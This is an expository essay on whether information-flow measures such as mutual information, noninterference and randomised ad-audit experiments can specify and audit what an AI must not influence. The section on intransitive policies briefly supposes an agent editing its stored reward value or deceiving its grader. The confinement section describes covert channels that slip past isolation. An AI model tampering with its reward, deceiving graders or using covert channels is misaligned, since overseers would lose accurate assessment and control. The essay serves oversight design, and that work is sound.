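# Can information-flow measures specify and audit what an AI must not influence?

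## What it means to forbid an influence, and the quantities that measure one

Information-flow measures quantify, usually in bits, how much one part of a system depends on another or affects it. They grew out of communication theory, and researchers have since applied them to computer programs that leak information, coupled physical systems and the heart rates of sleeping patients. They may also be useful in AI safety, where some proposals would let a system do its job but forbid it to influence some particular thing, such as its users' political opinions or the mechanism that rewards it. Such a ban is easy to write but much harder to check, partly because the word "influence" comes with no definition that a test could use. A measure of information flow might supply one.

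Even a system that only answers questions can need such a ban. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) consider a system rewarded only for correct answers. If it is asked for a stock's price a week ahead, traders who know its answer act on it, and the price moves. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and the company may fail because of the prediction, which then counts as correct. They conclude that such a system has an incentive to influence the world as well as to describe it.

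### A message, an opinion and the news

A smaller example is enough for most purposes. An assistant sends a reader a message, A, every morning. The reader has an opinion, V, about a proposed tax. V is the *protected variable*, meaning the one the assistant must not influence. The day's news, N, can affect both A and V, because the assistant draws on it when writing and the reader also hears it on the radio. To keep the arithmetic simple, A, V and N each take the value 1 for "favours the tax" or 0 for "goes against it".

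A *channel* is any route by which one variable can affect another. The channels from the news to the message and from the news to the opinion are harmless here, but a channel from the message to the opinion breaks the rule.

Someone enforcing the rule could use a measure in three ways. The first is to state the ban as a condition, such as requiring that some quantity computed from A and V be zero, so that the developer and an inspector don't have to interpret the word "influence". The second is to penalise breaches in training, where the developer subtracts the quantity from the system's reward so that training favours versions that score low on it. The third is to help audit a finished system using logs or experiments, perhaps without seeing inside it.

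A quantity that suits one purpose may be useless for another. The best definition of influence might require experiments on readers that nobody can run. If a quantity is used as a training penalty, training will lower it in whatever way is easiest, which may leave the reader as influenced as before.

### Counting uncertainty in bits

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. Learning that an event of probability p has happened yields log₂(1/p) bits of information, so rare events tell more than common ones. The entropy of X averages this over all the values X can take:

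H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ [1 / p(x)]

For a fair coin this gives ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1 bit. Two separate fair coins have four equally likely outcomes, so 2 bits, and a coin with heads on both sides has 0 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) Scarlett (2025), in *Information Theory*, stresses that the definition depends only on probabilities and leaves out importance, which is usually too subjective to quantify. This is a real limitation for a ban on influence, because a bit of influence over the reader's taste in soup counts the same as a bit of influence over the reader's vote.

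Write H(V|A) for the uncertainty about V that remains, on average, once A is known. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty:

I(A;V) = H(V) − H(V|A) = Σ p(a,v) log₂ [p(a,v) / (p(a) p(v))]

If A and V are two separate fair coins, knowing one leaves the other just as uncertain, so I(A;V) = 1 − 1 = 0. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. If V is a perfect copy of A, no uncertainty remains and I(A;V) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If V copies A with an error one time in ten, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. An opinion that matches the message on nine days out of ten therefore shares only about half a bit with it, so a small number of bits does not necessarily mean a weak association.

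Relative entropy compares two distributions, P and Q, over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

*Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) explains relative entropy, D(P‖Q), as the average number of extra bits a code uses if its designer assumed the distribution Q when the true one was P. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads three times in four, D(P‖Q) is 0.21 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.19, so the order matters. Mutual information is the relative entropy between the joint distribution of two variables, as P, and the distribution they would have if they were independent, as Q. For a coin and its perfect copy, P puts ½ on each of the two matching outcomes, while Q puts ¼ on each of the four possible outcomes. The sum is ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1 bit, as before. Although relative entropy is not symmetric in P and Q, mutual information is symmetric in its two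 variables (Weissman, 2024, *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information*).

Conditional mutual information asks how much A tells about V for someone who already knows N:

I(A;V|N) = H(V|N) − H(V|A,N)

Conditional mutual information can be larger than the plain version. For example, a contrary reader might adopt the message's view on days when the news goes against the tax, and the opposite view on days when the news favours it. The opinion V is then 1 exactly when the message A and the news N differ, an operation called XOR. If A and N are independent fair coin flips, the messages and opinions agree half the time over many days, and I(A;V) = 0. But someone who knows the news can work out the opinion from the message with certainty, so I(A;V|N) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

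### Seeing a message and setting one

All these quantities come from frequencies, from how often values occur together. To talk about influence one also needs a model of what causes what. A *causal diagram* is a graph whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects, with no loops. It says that intervening on a variable from outside can affect the variables downstream of it and none of those upstream. The probability of any full set of values is then a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes. With arrows from N to A, from N to V and from A to V, the product is

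P(n,a,v) = P(n) P(a|n) P(v|n,a)

An *intervention*, written do(A=a), sets A from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the formula this means deleting the factor P(a|n) and leaving the others as they were. The chance of an opinion v is then

P(v | do(A=a)) = Σ P(n) P(v|n,a), summed over n

Merely seeing the message a gives a different sum, with P(n|a) in place of P(n), because the message is also evidence about the day's news. In the simplest case, where V copies A and the news affects neither, V is certain to be 1 whether we set A to 1 or only see that it is 1. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) warn in *Quantifying Causal Influences* that, in general, seeing and setting give the same answer only if the dependence comes from a direct influence with no common cause.

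A common cause, or confounder, is a variable that affects two others and makes them dependent even when neither influences the other. Let N be the day's news, modeled as a fair coin flip. The assistant's message copies the news, so A = N. The reader never opens the message but hears the news on the radio, so V = N as well. The pair (A,V) is (0,0) on half the days and (1,1) on the rest. V has 1 bit of entropy, and knowing A removes all uncertainty about V, so I(A;V) = 1 bit, the maximum for two binary variables.

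If an experimenter overwrites the message with do(A=1), the news N is still a fair coin and the opinion V still copies it, so the probability that V is 1 is ½. The probability is also ½ under do(A=0), so setting the message has no effect on the opinion. Conditioning on the news gives the same result in this case, because N determines V and therefore I(A;V|N) = 0.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, give this calculation for two nodes in a network that copy the same random bit. Their own measure, which is based on interventions, gives a flow of 0 bits between the two nodes. They compare the method to tracing where a river's water goes by adding a dye that the river does not already contain and looking for it downstream. A message set from outside works like the dye because it does not depend on the news.

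It would be tempting to conclude that conditioning on the common cause settles the matter. A small change to the story shows otherwise. Let the assistant copy the news as before, and let the reader have no radio and adopt whatever the message says: A = N and V = A. Setting the message now determines the opinion completely. Yet N, A and V still agree every day, so the logs look exactly as they did for the reader who never opened the message. Mutual information is again 1 bit and conditional mutual information again 0, Janzing and colleagues having noted that the conditional version must vanish whenever one cause is a plain copy of the other. The trouble lies in the data. No day on record has the message saying one thing and the news another, and nobody can read off the logs what the reader would have thought on such a day. (One might object that an assistant which passes on the news faithfully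 does no harm. Perhaps so, but then the ban needs an exception for that, and someone has to write it.)

Mutual information also cannot be used to tell which way an influence runs, because it is symmetric, with I(A;V) = I(V;A). Suppose a fair coin flip, independent of the assistant, sets the reader's opinion V, and the assistant looks up the reader's old posts and writes a text A that repeats that opinion. A and V share 1 bit, but the assistant has influenced nothing. Schreiber observes that mutual information has no "directional sense" and that comparing one variable with a delayed version of the other helps, but still does not separate information that passed between them from information both received from elsewhere. He proposed transfer entropy as a replacement.

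| How the values arise | I(A;V) | I(A;V given N) | What setting A does to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and V both copy N | 1 bit | 0 | nothing |
| A copies N, V copies A | 1 bit | 0 | V follows A |
| A copies V, which ignores N | 1 bit | 1 bit | nothing |
| V is A XOR N, with A and N separate coins | 0 | 1 bit | flips V on any given day, with no change in V's overall frequencies |

Even an experiment can miss the message's influence on the contrary reader in the last row. Changing the message changes this reader's opinion every day, but an experiment that sets the message and records only how often each opinion occurs, without noting the news, finds each opinion half the time under both messages. Whether A and V are associated is a separate question from whether changing A would change V.

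### Keeping something clean and keeping something secret

In computer security, a ban on information flow is called *confidentiality* if it keeps secrets from reaching the public side, and *integrity* if it keeps untrusted inputs from reaching the trusted side. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) presents both as instances of noninterference, the property that changing one party's inputs never changes what another party observes. A ban on influence is an integrity requirement in which the assistant is on the untrusted side and the reader's opinion is on the trusted side.

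An integrity rule restricts influence in only one direction. In *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld give the example of an aircraft, where nothing in the in-flight entertainment system may affect the autopilot, but the autopilot may send the estimated time of arrival to the passengers' screens. Similarly, a rule that forbids an assistant's message from influencing the reader's opinion still allows the opinion to shape the message. A privacy rule would forbid the opinion from shaping the message but allow the message to influence the opinion. An assistant that knows nothing about its readers satisfies even the strictest privacy rule, yet it can still send them all the same propaganda. A developer who uses privacy tools to enforce integrity therefore has to reverse the direction they restrict.

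*Leakage*, the standard measure for secrets, is the mutual information between secret inputs and public outputs, given the public inputs. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, swap the labels to define *contamination*, the mutual information between untrusted inputs and trusted outputs, given the trusted inputs. They credit this duality to earlier work by Biba. With the news as the trusted input, the contamination of the reader's opinion is I(A;V|N). In one of their examples, a program outputs the XOR of two random bits, one untrusted and one trusted. Its contamination is 1 bit, the same as for the contrary reader. However, the untrusted bit in their example is independent of the trusted one. When the assistant copies the news, as in the table's second row, its output depends on the trusted input, and the same formula gives 0 for a reader who believes every word.

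Clarkson and Schneider also separate two uses that resemble the jobs above. A monitor could track the contamination in a single run and limit it while the program is running. An analysis of the program's code might bound the average contamination over all runs before the program runs.

Integrity mirrors confidentiality except in one respect. A system can damage integrity without any outside input by computing something incorrectly, a point Birgisson and colleagues take from earlier work. Likewise, a reader can form a foolish opinion unaided, so a ban on influence ensures only that the assistant did not cause it.

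### The nine cases

In the next nine cases, researchers defined, proposed or used one of these tools. Noninterference, for users kept apart on a shared computer, tests whether a ban can be absolute. Experiments on Google's ad system test whether outsiders can detect an influence by setting inputs themselves. Transfer entropy, tried on Twitter users and coupled time series, tests how far timing can reveal the direction of influence. Causal strength tests whether cutting an arrow in a diagram can measure it. Leakage budgets and a penalty on empowerment test whether a cap on an agent's bits can replace a ban, while a proposal to define a person's boundary by mutual information tests whether the same mathematics can define what needs protecting. The ban on a recommender aiming at its users' preferences applies to the system's incentive, not its effect. A policy trained to hide a variable tests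 how well anyone can estimate mutual information from samples. The last case concerns language-model agents that track where their data came from, for which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) treats integrity and confidentiality as two separate axes.

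## Users kept apart on a shared computer: noninterference

Computer-security researchers needed to prevent influence between users of a shared computer long before AI assistants existed. When people who handle secrets share a machine with people who have no clearance, access rules usually state who may read or write each file. But these rules don't define what counts as a leak, because a program can reveal a secret without sharing a file.

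Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. He listed several ways the program could leak data. It can hide a few bits in the bill. If the system lets only one program at a time open a certain file, the program can hold the file open to signal 1 or close it to signal 0, and the owner reads the bit by trying to open the file. The program can also vary how heavily it loads the machine while the owner watches the machine slow down. Lampson called this last route a *covert channel* because nobody intended it for communication. He noted that suitable coding can get a message through such a channel however small the effect, as long as it is not zero. He doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

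Another weakness of access rules is that the best-known set, by Bell and LaPadula, does not define what it means to "observe" or "alter" a file. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) points out that someone can swap the two meanings, obey every rule and still leak secrets.

### Deleting one user's commands

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by what users can see, without specifying how to enforce it. They modeled the computer as a machine with a set of states, including a starting state, and a set of users who give it commands. One function takes the current state, a user and a command, and returns the next state. Another takes a state and a user, and returns what that user sees.

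Let w be any finite sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let out(w,u) be what user u sees after the machine has run w from the start. For a group of users G, the *purge* P(w) is the same sequence with every command by a member of G deleted. G does not interfere with a second group G′ if

out(w,u) = out(P(w),u) for every sequence w and every user u in G′

A security policy is a set of such statements. In a policy that protects secrets, G contains the "high" users, who handle the secrets, and G′ contains the "low" users, who must not learn them.

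UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026), from a course on computer security, illustrates this with a machine that stores a secret bit, initially 0, and a public bit, initially 1. Heidi is the high user, and Lucy is the low user, who sees only the public bit. In a faulty design, each command either flips both bits or does nothing. Suppose Heidi does nothing, Lucy flips and then Heidi flips. The public bit goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, so Lucy sees 1. Without Heidi's commands, Lucy would see 0, so Heidi has interfered.

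In the repaired design, each user flips only their own bit. In the example sequence, Lucy now sees 0 at the end with or without Heidi's commands. The repaired machine passes for every other sequence too, because the public bit depends only on how many times Lucy has flipped it, and the purge leaves all her flips in place.

The faulty machine also passes some sequences. If Heidi flips twice in a row, the flips cancel and Lucy sees what she would have seen without Heidi. Noninterference compares two runs, one of which may never have taken place, so an auditor cannot detect a violation from a log of a single run. Barthe classes noninterference as a hyperproperty, meaning a property of a system's whole set of runs.

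### The assistant as the high user

The same definition applies to integrity. One of Goguen and Meseguer's examples concerns the commands that create, change or delete a certain file. If those commands do not interfere with a user, no one can use them to change what that user reads from the file.

We can apply noninterference to an AI by treating its actions as the high inputs and the variable it must not influence as the low output. Deleting all the AI's actions from any sequence of events must then leave that variable unchanged.

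This test gives the right verdict on all four readers from the table in the previous section, including the two whose logs were identical. The reader who ignores the message and copies the radio passes, as does the reader whose opinion the assistant merely repeats. The reader who believes every message fails. The contrary reader also fails, because on any given day the two possible messages produce opposite opinions, so one of them must change what this reader would have thought with no message.

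The definition can separate those two because w ranges over all sequences, including days when the message contradicts the news. It treats the assistant's messages as free choices, even if this assistant would never write most of them. That is stricter than asking whether the assistant as built will influence anyone. The definition also assumes that somebody knows what the reader would think on days when the message and the news conflict.

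### Checking one step at a time

Nobody can try infinitely many sequences. Goguen and Meseguer's later method, called *unwinding*, replaces them with conditions on single steps. One first decides, for each user, which states look alike to that user. For Lucy, two states look alike if they have the same public bit. In Rushby's version, three conditions are then enough:

- Output consistency: if two states look alike to a user, that user gets the same output in both.
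- Step consistency: if two states look alike to a user, they still look alike after the same command has run in each.
- Local respect: a command by someone who must not influence the user leaves the machine in a state that looks, to that user, like the one before.

The proof runs the full command sequence and the purged one side by side. If the purge kept the next command, both runs execute it, and step consistency keeps them looking alike to the user. If the purge deleted it, only the full run executes it, and local respect ensures that the user sees no change. The runs therefore still look alike to the user at the end, so by output consistency the user gets the same output from both.

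Lucy's faulty machine satisfies output consistency and step consistency but breaks local respect, because Heidi's flip changes the public bit. The machine has only four states and a few commands, so a reader can check this by hand. Rushby also proved a converse, that for every secure machine, some choice of look-alike states meets all three conditions. In a large system, the difficulty is finding that choice.

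### Influence through an approved intermediary

Plain noninterference cannot express a rule such as "only by way of the censor". Rushby's main example is an encryption device. Messages arrive on its red side and leave on its black side. Their contents must pass through the encryption unit, while their headers, which the network has to read, go through a bypass. The red side has to influence the black side, so a rule forbidding all influence is too strong, but removing the rule would allow unencrypted contents to pass directly from red to black.

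Rushby's solution, which builds on work by Haigh and Young, changes the purge so that it deletes a command by the red side only if no approved intermediary acts afterwards to pass on its effect. In a simplified version of one of his examples, user U sets a register u to 1, intermediary W copies u into a register x, and user X reads x. If they act in that order, X sees a 1. The purge keeps U's action because W acted after it, so this is allowed. In an insecure variant, X reads u directly. If U acts and then X does, X sees a 1. The purge deletes U's action because W did not act after it, and X would then see a 0, so the definition detects the leak. Security experts call such policies *intransitive*, because U may influence W and W may influence X, but U may not influence X directly.

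An AI agent's reward needs a rule of this kind. The agent ought to influence its reward, since better work should earn more, but only through the grader that assesses the work. An intransitive policy would let the agent earn a score but forbid it to edit the stored value. The policy would not stop the agent from deceiving the grader, because that influence passes through the approved channel. Rushby likewise treats what an intermediary such as the encryption device must do as a separate problem.

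### Random systems and combined systems

So far, the same inputs always produce the same outputs. For a machine that involves chance, it is too weak to require only that high inputs never change which low outputs are possible, as McLean shows in *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990). A command that prints, at random, either the secret or a meaningless string meets this requirement, because any output could have come from any secret. But if the secret is one bit, and the command prints it half the time and a fair coin flip otherwise, the output matches the secret with probability ½ + ½ · ½ = ¾. Likewise, a message that raises the chance of the reader favouring the tax from ¼ to ¾ would meet the requirement, since both opinions remain possible.

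The probabilistic version requires that, for any fixed low inputs, the chance of each low output is the same whatever the high users do. When this holds, the contamination defined in the previous section is 0 bits. Gray (1992) developed the theory in two forms, one based on Goguen and Meseguer's definition and a strictly stronger one based on McLean's work.

Programs that are secure separately can leak secrets when combined. An example from UC Davis has three programs. Hughie reads secrets but has no output, while Louie and Dewey write to a public output but have no input. Each is secure by itself because it has either nothing to leak or nowhere to leak it. In the combined system, Louie and Dewey send messages to Hughie through separate buffers. Each buffer holds one message, and the sender must wait while it is full. Louie and Dewey must each send two messages before writing to the public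 output, where Louie writes 0 and Dewey writes 1. Hughie reads a secret bit. If it is 0, Hughie takes a message from Louie's buffer, so Louie can send its second message and write 0 while Dewey is still waiting. If the bit is 1, Hughie empties Dewey's buffer instead, and Dewey writes 1. Anyone who sees which number appears first can therefore learn the secret bit.

Information leaks through the waiting, which nobody had listed as one of Hughie's outputs. So even if an inspector has cleared an assistant and a news feed separately, the two may still leak when combined. A stricter property survives combination, but it also rules out harmless systems, such as one that only copies public input to a secret file.

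### The seL4 proof

A full-scale example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that manages memory and lets programs communicate. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), proved that its 8,830 lines of C code can keep programs in separate partitions and let information pass between them only where the configuration allows. A computer checked every step of the proof.

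They used a property called *nonleakage*, which protects the contents of partitions, instead of the purge. The kernel gives partitions their turns on a fixed schedule, so each can work out how many turns the others have had, and no proof could show that this is hidden. If two states the system can reach agree on the contents of a partition p, on the scheduler's data and on every partition allowed to send information to p during the next n steps, then p must have the same contents in both after those n steps, whatever else differed at the start. The team proved this with a single-step unwinding condition on an abstract specification of the kernel. An earlier proof had shown that the C code does only what the specification allows, which let them carry the result over to the code.

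The work took about 51 person-months, on top of 25 person-years for the earlier proof. It also exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last access token for it disappears, so a partition that gives up its own token might detect whether another partition still holds one. The team closed this channel by requiring the initial setup to keep a spare copy of every token that crosses a partition boundary. Attempting a proof is a more systematic way to find channels than thinking of them one by one, as Lampson did, but it finds only channels that the model can represent.

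Murray and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the startup code are correct, that devices cannot write to memory directly, and that the timer is the only interrupt switched on. If someone moved the kernel to a chip with extra registers that the kernel never reads or clears, one partition could leave data there for the next, and the proof might still succeed.

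Timing is the largest omission. A partition can overrun its turn by calling the kernel just before the turn ends, and programs that share a memory cache can affect one another's speed. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the seL4 verification does not model time and so cannot rule out timing channels. It proposes proofs for hardware that satisfies a suitable contract. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) works toward such proofs by building on the existing seL4 ones. Separately, the seL4 Foundation has announced that the firm Proofcraft has completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, again under stated assumptions.

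### A reader in place of a register

A team could write down every kind of state in seL4 and every step between states, but nobody can do this for a reader. No known function takes a person's state of mind and a message and returns the next state of mind, so unwinding can't be applied. The list of routes by which the assistant could influence a reader is also open-ended. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function covers everything the system shows its users, and they leave out whatever users learn in other ways. For example, a reader who never opens the assistant's messages may hear about them from a colleague who does.

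The definition also forbids every effect, however small. If the assistant reminds the reader of a dentist's appointment, and the reader therefore misses the radio news and forms a different opinion about the tax that evening, that single sequence violates the rule. An assistant that satisfied the rule for a real person's opinions would probably have to do nothing at all. McLean considers noninterference too strong even for ordinary computers, whose operators accept that secret work may affect public messages about free storage or busy devices. Lampson had already suggested the less demanding approach of limiting a covert channel's capacity, which leakage budgets counted in bits follow.

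Zero influence is a more reasonable demand when the protected variable is inside a computer. Murray and colleagues build on an earlier seL4 proof that a partition with only read access to another does not change anything in it. This guarantee could protect a stored score or a log of the agent's actions. Another option within software is to track labels on data. A policy reviewed in *Flowsh* (2026) permits an AI agent's action only if the decision to take it depends entirely on trusted inputs.

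### Counting the program as an input

Even with a complete model, someone has to decide what counts as an input. McLean considers a program that turns a public seed into a secret cryptographic key. If it also prints every key on a public screen, noninterference still holds, because no high user has typed anything for the purge to delete.

An assistant that writes its morning message unprompted could pass in the same way. If the inspector models the assistant as part of the machine and lists only people's commands as inputs, the assistant runs whether or not those commands are purged, so it passes regardless of how it affects its readers. McLean's remedy is to count programs as inputs too. The inspector would then have to compare the reader's opinion with and without the assistant.

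It might seem simpler to forget about inputs and look for statistical dependence. McLean tries this as well. Let H and L be the contents of the high and low files at each moment t. The requirement would be

P(L at t | H and L at t−1) = P(L at t | L at t−1)

so that knowing the high files never helps to predict the low ones. (Transfer entropy, which Schreiber proposed ten years later, measures departures from an equation of this form.) But consider a system with strict record-keeping. Before a low user's entry goes into a low file, the system must copy it into a high audit file, so that a crash cannot destroy the record. The audit file now predicts the low file perfectly one moment ahead, and the equation fails. Yet nothing has leaked, since the low user's own entry caused both.

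McLean concludes that a breach requires a causal dependence as well as a statistical one. He also tries conditioning on the full history of all the files, which may handle the audit example, but he leaves open whether this would separate cause from correlation in more complex cases. The purge avoids the problem because it involves changing the inputs and observing the result, as in an experiment. A later theorem equates interference with causal effect.

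## Google's ad system: testing for influence by experiment

Noninterference compares what a system did with what it would have done on other inputs. The system's owner can make that comparison by reading the code or by running the system on both sets of inputs. Most people who want to audit an online service can do neither. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) asks what they can still establish. Its main example is whether particular facts about a visitor, such as the sites they have browsed, affect the ads that Google's advertising system shows them.

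In the previous section's terms, the fact about the visitor is the high input and the ads are the low output. A rule that ads must not depend on a visitor's gender therefore has the same form as a rule that a reader's opinion must not depend on an assistant's messages.

### No code and no reset

The auditor in this setting can choose only some of the inputs and see only some of the outputs. The auditor has no access to the program or any model of it, cannot see or set its internal state, and has little control over its surroundings. This gives the auditor less power than a software tester, who can restart the program from the same state, but more than someone who only monitors the system and cannot supply any inputs.

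Tschantz and colleagues prove that an auditor in this position can never be certain that a system interferes, because any black-box method that ever reports interference can be wrong when it does (Theorem 1). Suppose a method reports interference after a session with one system. A second system could replay the outputs recorded in that session, whatever anyone types. It ignores its inputs, so it has noninterference. But a session with the same inputs would look identical, so the method would again report interference, this time falsely.

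Theorem 2 is the counterpart for methods that certify noninterference. Here the second system copies the original as long as it receives the inputs used in the session, but gives a different output if the first input is anything else. The auditor never tried another first input, so the method also certifies this second system, even though it interferes. The construction needs only that there be at least two possible high inputs and two possible low outputs. Both theorems hold even if the system is deterministic and the auditor sees every input and output.

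An auditor of the morning messages has the same problem. A reader who favours the tax after reading a message might have favoured it anyway, and nobody can go back and send that reader a different message.

The theorems rule out certainty, but they leave room for verdicts that are very probably right. To get these, Tschantz and colleagues connect interference to causation. They say that X has an effect on Y, with Z held at z, if there are two values x₁ and x₂ for which

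P(Y | do(X=x₁), do(Z=z)) ≠ P(Y | do(X=x₂), do(Z=z))

Their Theorem 3 states that a system has probabilistic interference exactly when, for some fixed sequence of low inputs, the high inputs have an effect on the low outputs. Two of the paper's definitions are worded as if the effect ran the other way, but their formulas agree with the theorem. The proof turns the system into a causal diagram with a variable for each input and output at each moment, and shows that feeding in a sequence of inputs amounts to intervening on those variables.

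McLean had concluded that a security breach requires a causal dependence. Theorem 3 makes this link exact for noninterference, so any method that scientists trust for finding causes, especially the randomised trial, is also a test for information flow.

The theorem requires the low inputs to stay fixed, but for Google these include advertisers' bids, which no outsider controls. Tschantz and colleagues therefore treat Google and its advertisers as a single system, so that the bids become internal messages. This means that any effect they find belongs to the combined system. Google might pass a fact about the visitor to an advertiser, who then bids differently, and the visitor would see the same change in ads as if Google had made the choice itself.

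### Shuffling the labels

A randomised trial needs several units to compare, and Google is only one system. Tschantz and colleagues therefore use fresh browsers as the units, each with its own cookies and history, to stand in for separate people. They randomly assign some browsers to a treatment, such as visiting car websites, and leave the others idle for the same length of time. All the browsers then load the same news page and record the ads.

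Before the treatment the browsers are *exchangeable*, meaning that only chance decides which group each one joins. If the treatment has no effect, they stay exchangeable afterwards, and the labels "treated" and "idle" are arbitrary. The *permutation test* therefore shuffles the labels and checks how often the difference between the shuffled groups is at least as large as the real one.

In a small example, three of six browsers visit car websites. Those three then see 9, 7 and 4 car ads, while the three idle browsers see 5, 2 and 1, so the totals differ by 12. Of the 20 ways to choose three browsers from six, only two give a difference of 12 or more, the actual grouping and the one that swaps the browser with 4 ads for the one with 5. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if visiting the sites has no effect, is therefore 2/20 = 0.1.

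In general, let y be the list of results, s(y) the measure of difference (12 in the example) and π any reordering of the n results. Then

p = (1/n!) Σ I[s(y) ≤ s(π(y))], summed over all n! reorderings

where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Six browsers can't achieve that, because even a perfect separation gives 1/20. Ten browsers, five in each group, allow 252 groupings and a p-value as low as 1/252, or about 0.004. An earlier study of Google's ads by Guha and colleagues used only three browsers, too few for any result to be significant on this test.

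The permutation test is useful here mainly because, unlike many common tests, it doesn't require the units to be independent of each other. Browsers that draw on the same pool of ads are not independent. Tschantz and colleagues found in all four of their comparisons that a browser running alone received a wider range of ads than one running alongside seven others (37 different ads against 25 in one comparison).

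The widely used chi-squared test produces false alarms because it treats every ad as a separate observation. In 20 runs with ten browsers each, five of which had visited car sites, it found a significant difference all 20 times, with p-values as small as 10⁻³³. A permutation test based on the number of car-related ads found one 18 times. The team then repeated the experiment with both groups idle, so there was no effect to find. The chi-squared test still reported 12 significant differences, against one for each version of the permutation test.

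The permutation test can also miss a real effect if the measure of difference is poor. One version recorded only whether a browser had received any car-related ad, and it detected no effect in any of the 20 runs with car-site visitors, although the ads had plainly changed.

### AdFisher and the $200,000 jobs

Choosing a good measure by hand means guessing how the ads will differ. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used machine learning to choose the measure. Their tool, AdFisher, runs the simulated users, which they call agents, and trains a classifier to tell from an agent's ads which group the agent was in. It then tests the classifier on agents held out from training. If the groups receive the same kinds of ads, the classifier should be right about half the time. Its accuracy on the held-out agents serves as the measure of difference in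 a permutation test.

The held-out agents matter because a classifier that searches thousands of ads will always find some pattern that separates the groups it was trained on. AdFisher looks for many patterns in the training data but tests only one of them on the held-out agents.

The team's computer could run only ten agents at once, and ads change from hour to hour. AdFisher therefore ran agents in blocks of ten, with five in each group, and shuffled labels only within a block. Most experiments used 100 blocks, or 1,000 agents, with data from 900 agents used to train the classifier and data from the other 100 used to test it.

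In one experiment, half the agents set their gender to female and half set it to male on Google's Ad Settings page, where users can view and edit what Google has inferred about them. All the agents then visited the 100 most popular employment websites and collected ads from the *Times of India* site. The classifier identified the gender of 93% of the held-out agents. The p-value was 0.0000053, or 0.0000265 after a correction for running five gender experiments.

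The ad that best identified the male group came from a career-coaching service and was headed "$200k+ Jobs - Execs Only". Google showed it 1,816 times to the male group and 311 times to the female group. It reached 402 of the 500 male agents and 60 of the 500 female ones.

The other four experiments found nothing significant:

| Gender experiment (2014) | Accuracy | Unadjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
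| Job sites, *Times of India*, May | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| Job sites, *Guardian*, July | 57% | 0.12 |
| Job sites and ten popular sites, *Times of India*, July | 56% | 0.14 |
| Job sites, *Times of India*, July | 55% | 0.20 |
| No job sites, *Times of India*, May | 48% | 0.77 |

The experiments in the third and last rows differ from the May experiment in what the agents browsed, but the July run in the fourth row repeated it exactly. By then the coaching service had almost stopped advertising. Its two ads appeared 2,170 times in May but only 48 times in July, and all 48 July appearances were to male agents. Datta and colleagues think a longer July run might have reached significance. The May result is solid evidence that gender affected the ads that month, on that site, for agents that behaved that way, but it rests largely on one advertiser.

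Random assignment also makes mutual information a better measure of influence in these experiments. Because a random draw sets the gender, the gender and the ads have no common cause, and any information they share must come from an effect of the setting. A guess about a fair coin flip that is right 93% of the time shares at least 0.63 bits with the flip, and the ads must share at least as much with the gender as a guess based on them does. The 93% is itself an estimate from 100 agents, and estimating mutual information from samples has its own limits. Low accuracy does not give a matching upper bound. An accuracy of 55% may mean that the ads hold little information about gender, or that this classifier failed to find it.

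A second set of experiments tested whether Google's settings page was complete. Half the agents visited the 100 most popular websites about substance abuse while the others waited. Afterwards the settings page listed no interests for any agent, but the two groups saw different ads. The classifier was right 81% of the time, with a p-value of 0.0000053 (0.0000424 after correction). The visits had therefore affected the ads without showing up on the settings page. Ads for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed appeared more than 3,300 times to agents that had visited the sites and never to the others. The difference was significant in all three variations of the experiment, including one that collected ads from the *Guardian*.

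But the experiment doesn't show that Google had inferred an interest in substance abuse. Watershed's website was among the 100 that the agents visited, and advertisers can pay to show ads to people who have visited their site. Random assignment lets us conclude that the treatment caused the difference, but not which of the 100 visits were responsible. A trial of the assistant's messages would have the same problem. If readers who receive them change their minds about the tax, the cause might be the argument, the tone or the daily reminder that the tax exists.

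### Whom to blame, and what a null result means

Datta and colleagues could not determine who was responsible for the job ads being shown mostly to men. Google might have chosen to do this, or the coaching service might have asked for men or for some group that happens to be mostly male. An algorithm that maximises clicks might also have learned that men click on such ads more often, without anyone intending the result. An outsider would see the same ads in each case. Google and the advertisers have enough information to find out, and Datta and colleagues suggest that each could use AdFisher to audit the other.

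Whether this matters depends on how the ban is worded. If the rule is that visitors of different genders must see the same job ads, it has been broken no matter who is at fault. But testing whether Google broke a rule that applies only to Google requires an experiment that holds the advertisers' bids fixed, which only an insider could run.

An experiment of this kind also cannot show that an influence is absent. Neither visits to websites about infertility (p = 0.11) nor visits to adult websites (p = 0.42) produced a significant difference in ads, and Datta and colleagues list both results as inconclusive. An effect might be too small to detect with 1,000 agents, or it might appear only after a longer delay. All the agents also ran on one machine, so Google might have recognised them as automated and treated them differently from ordinary visitors.

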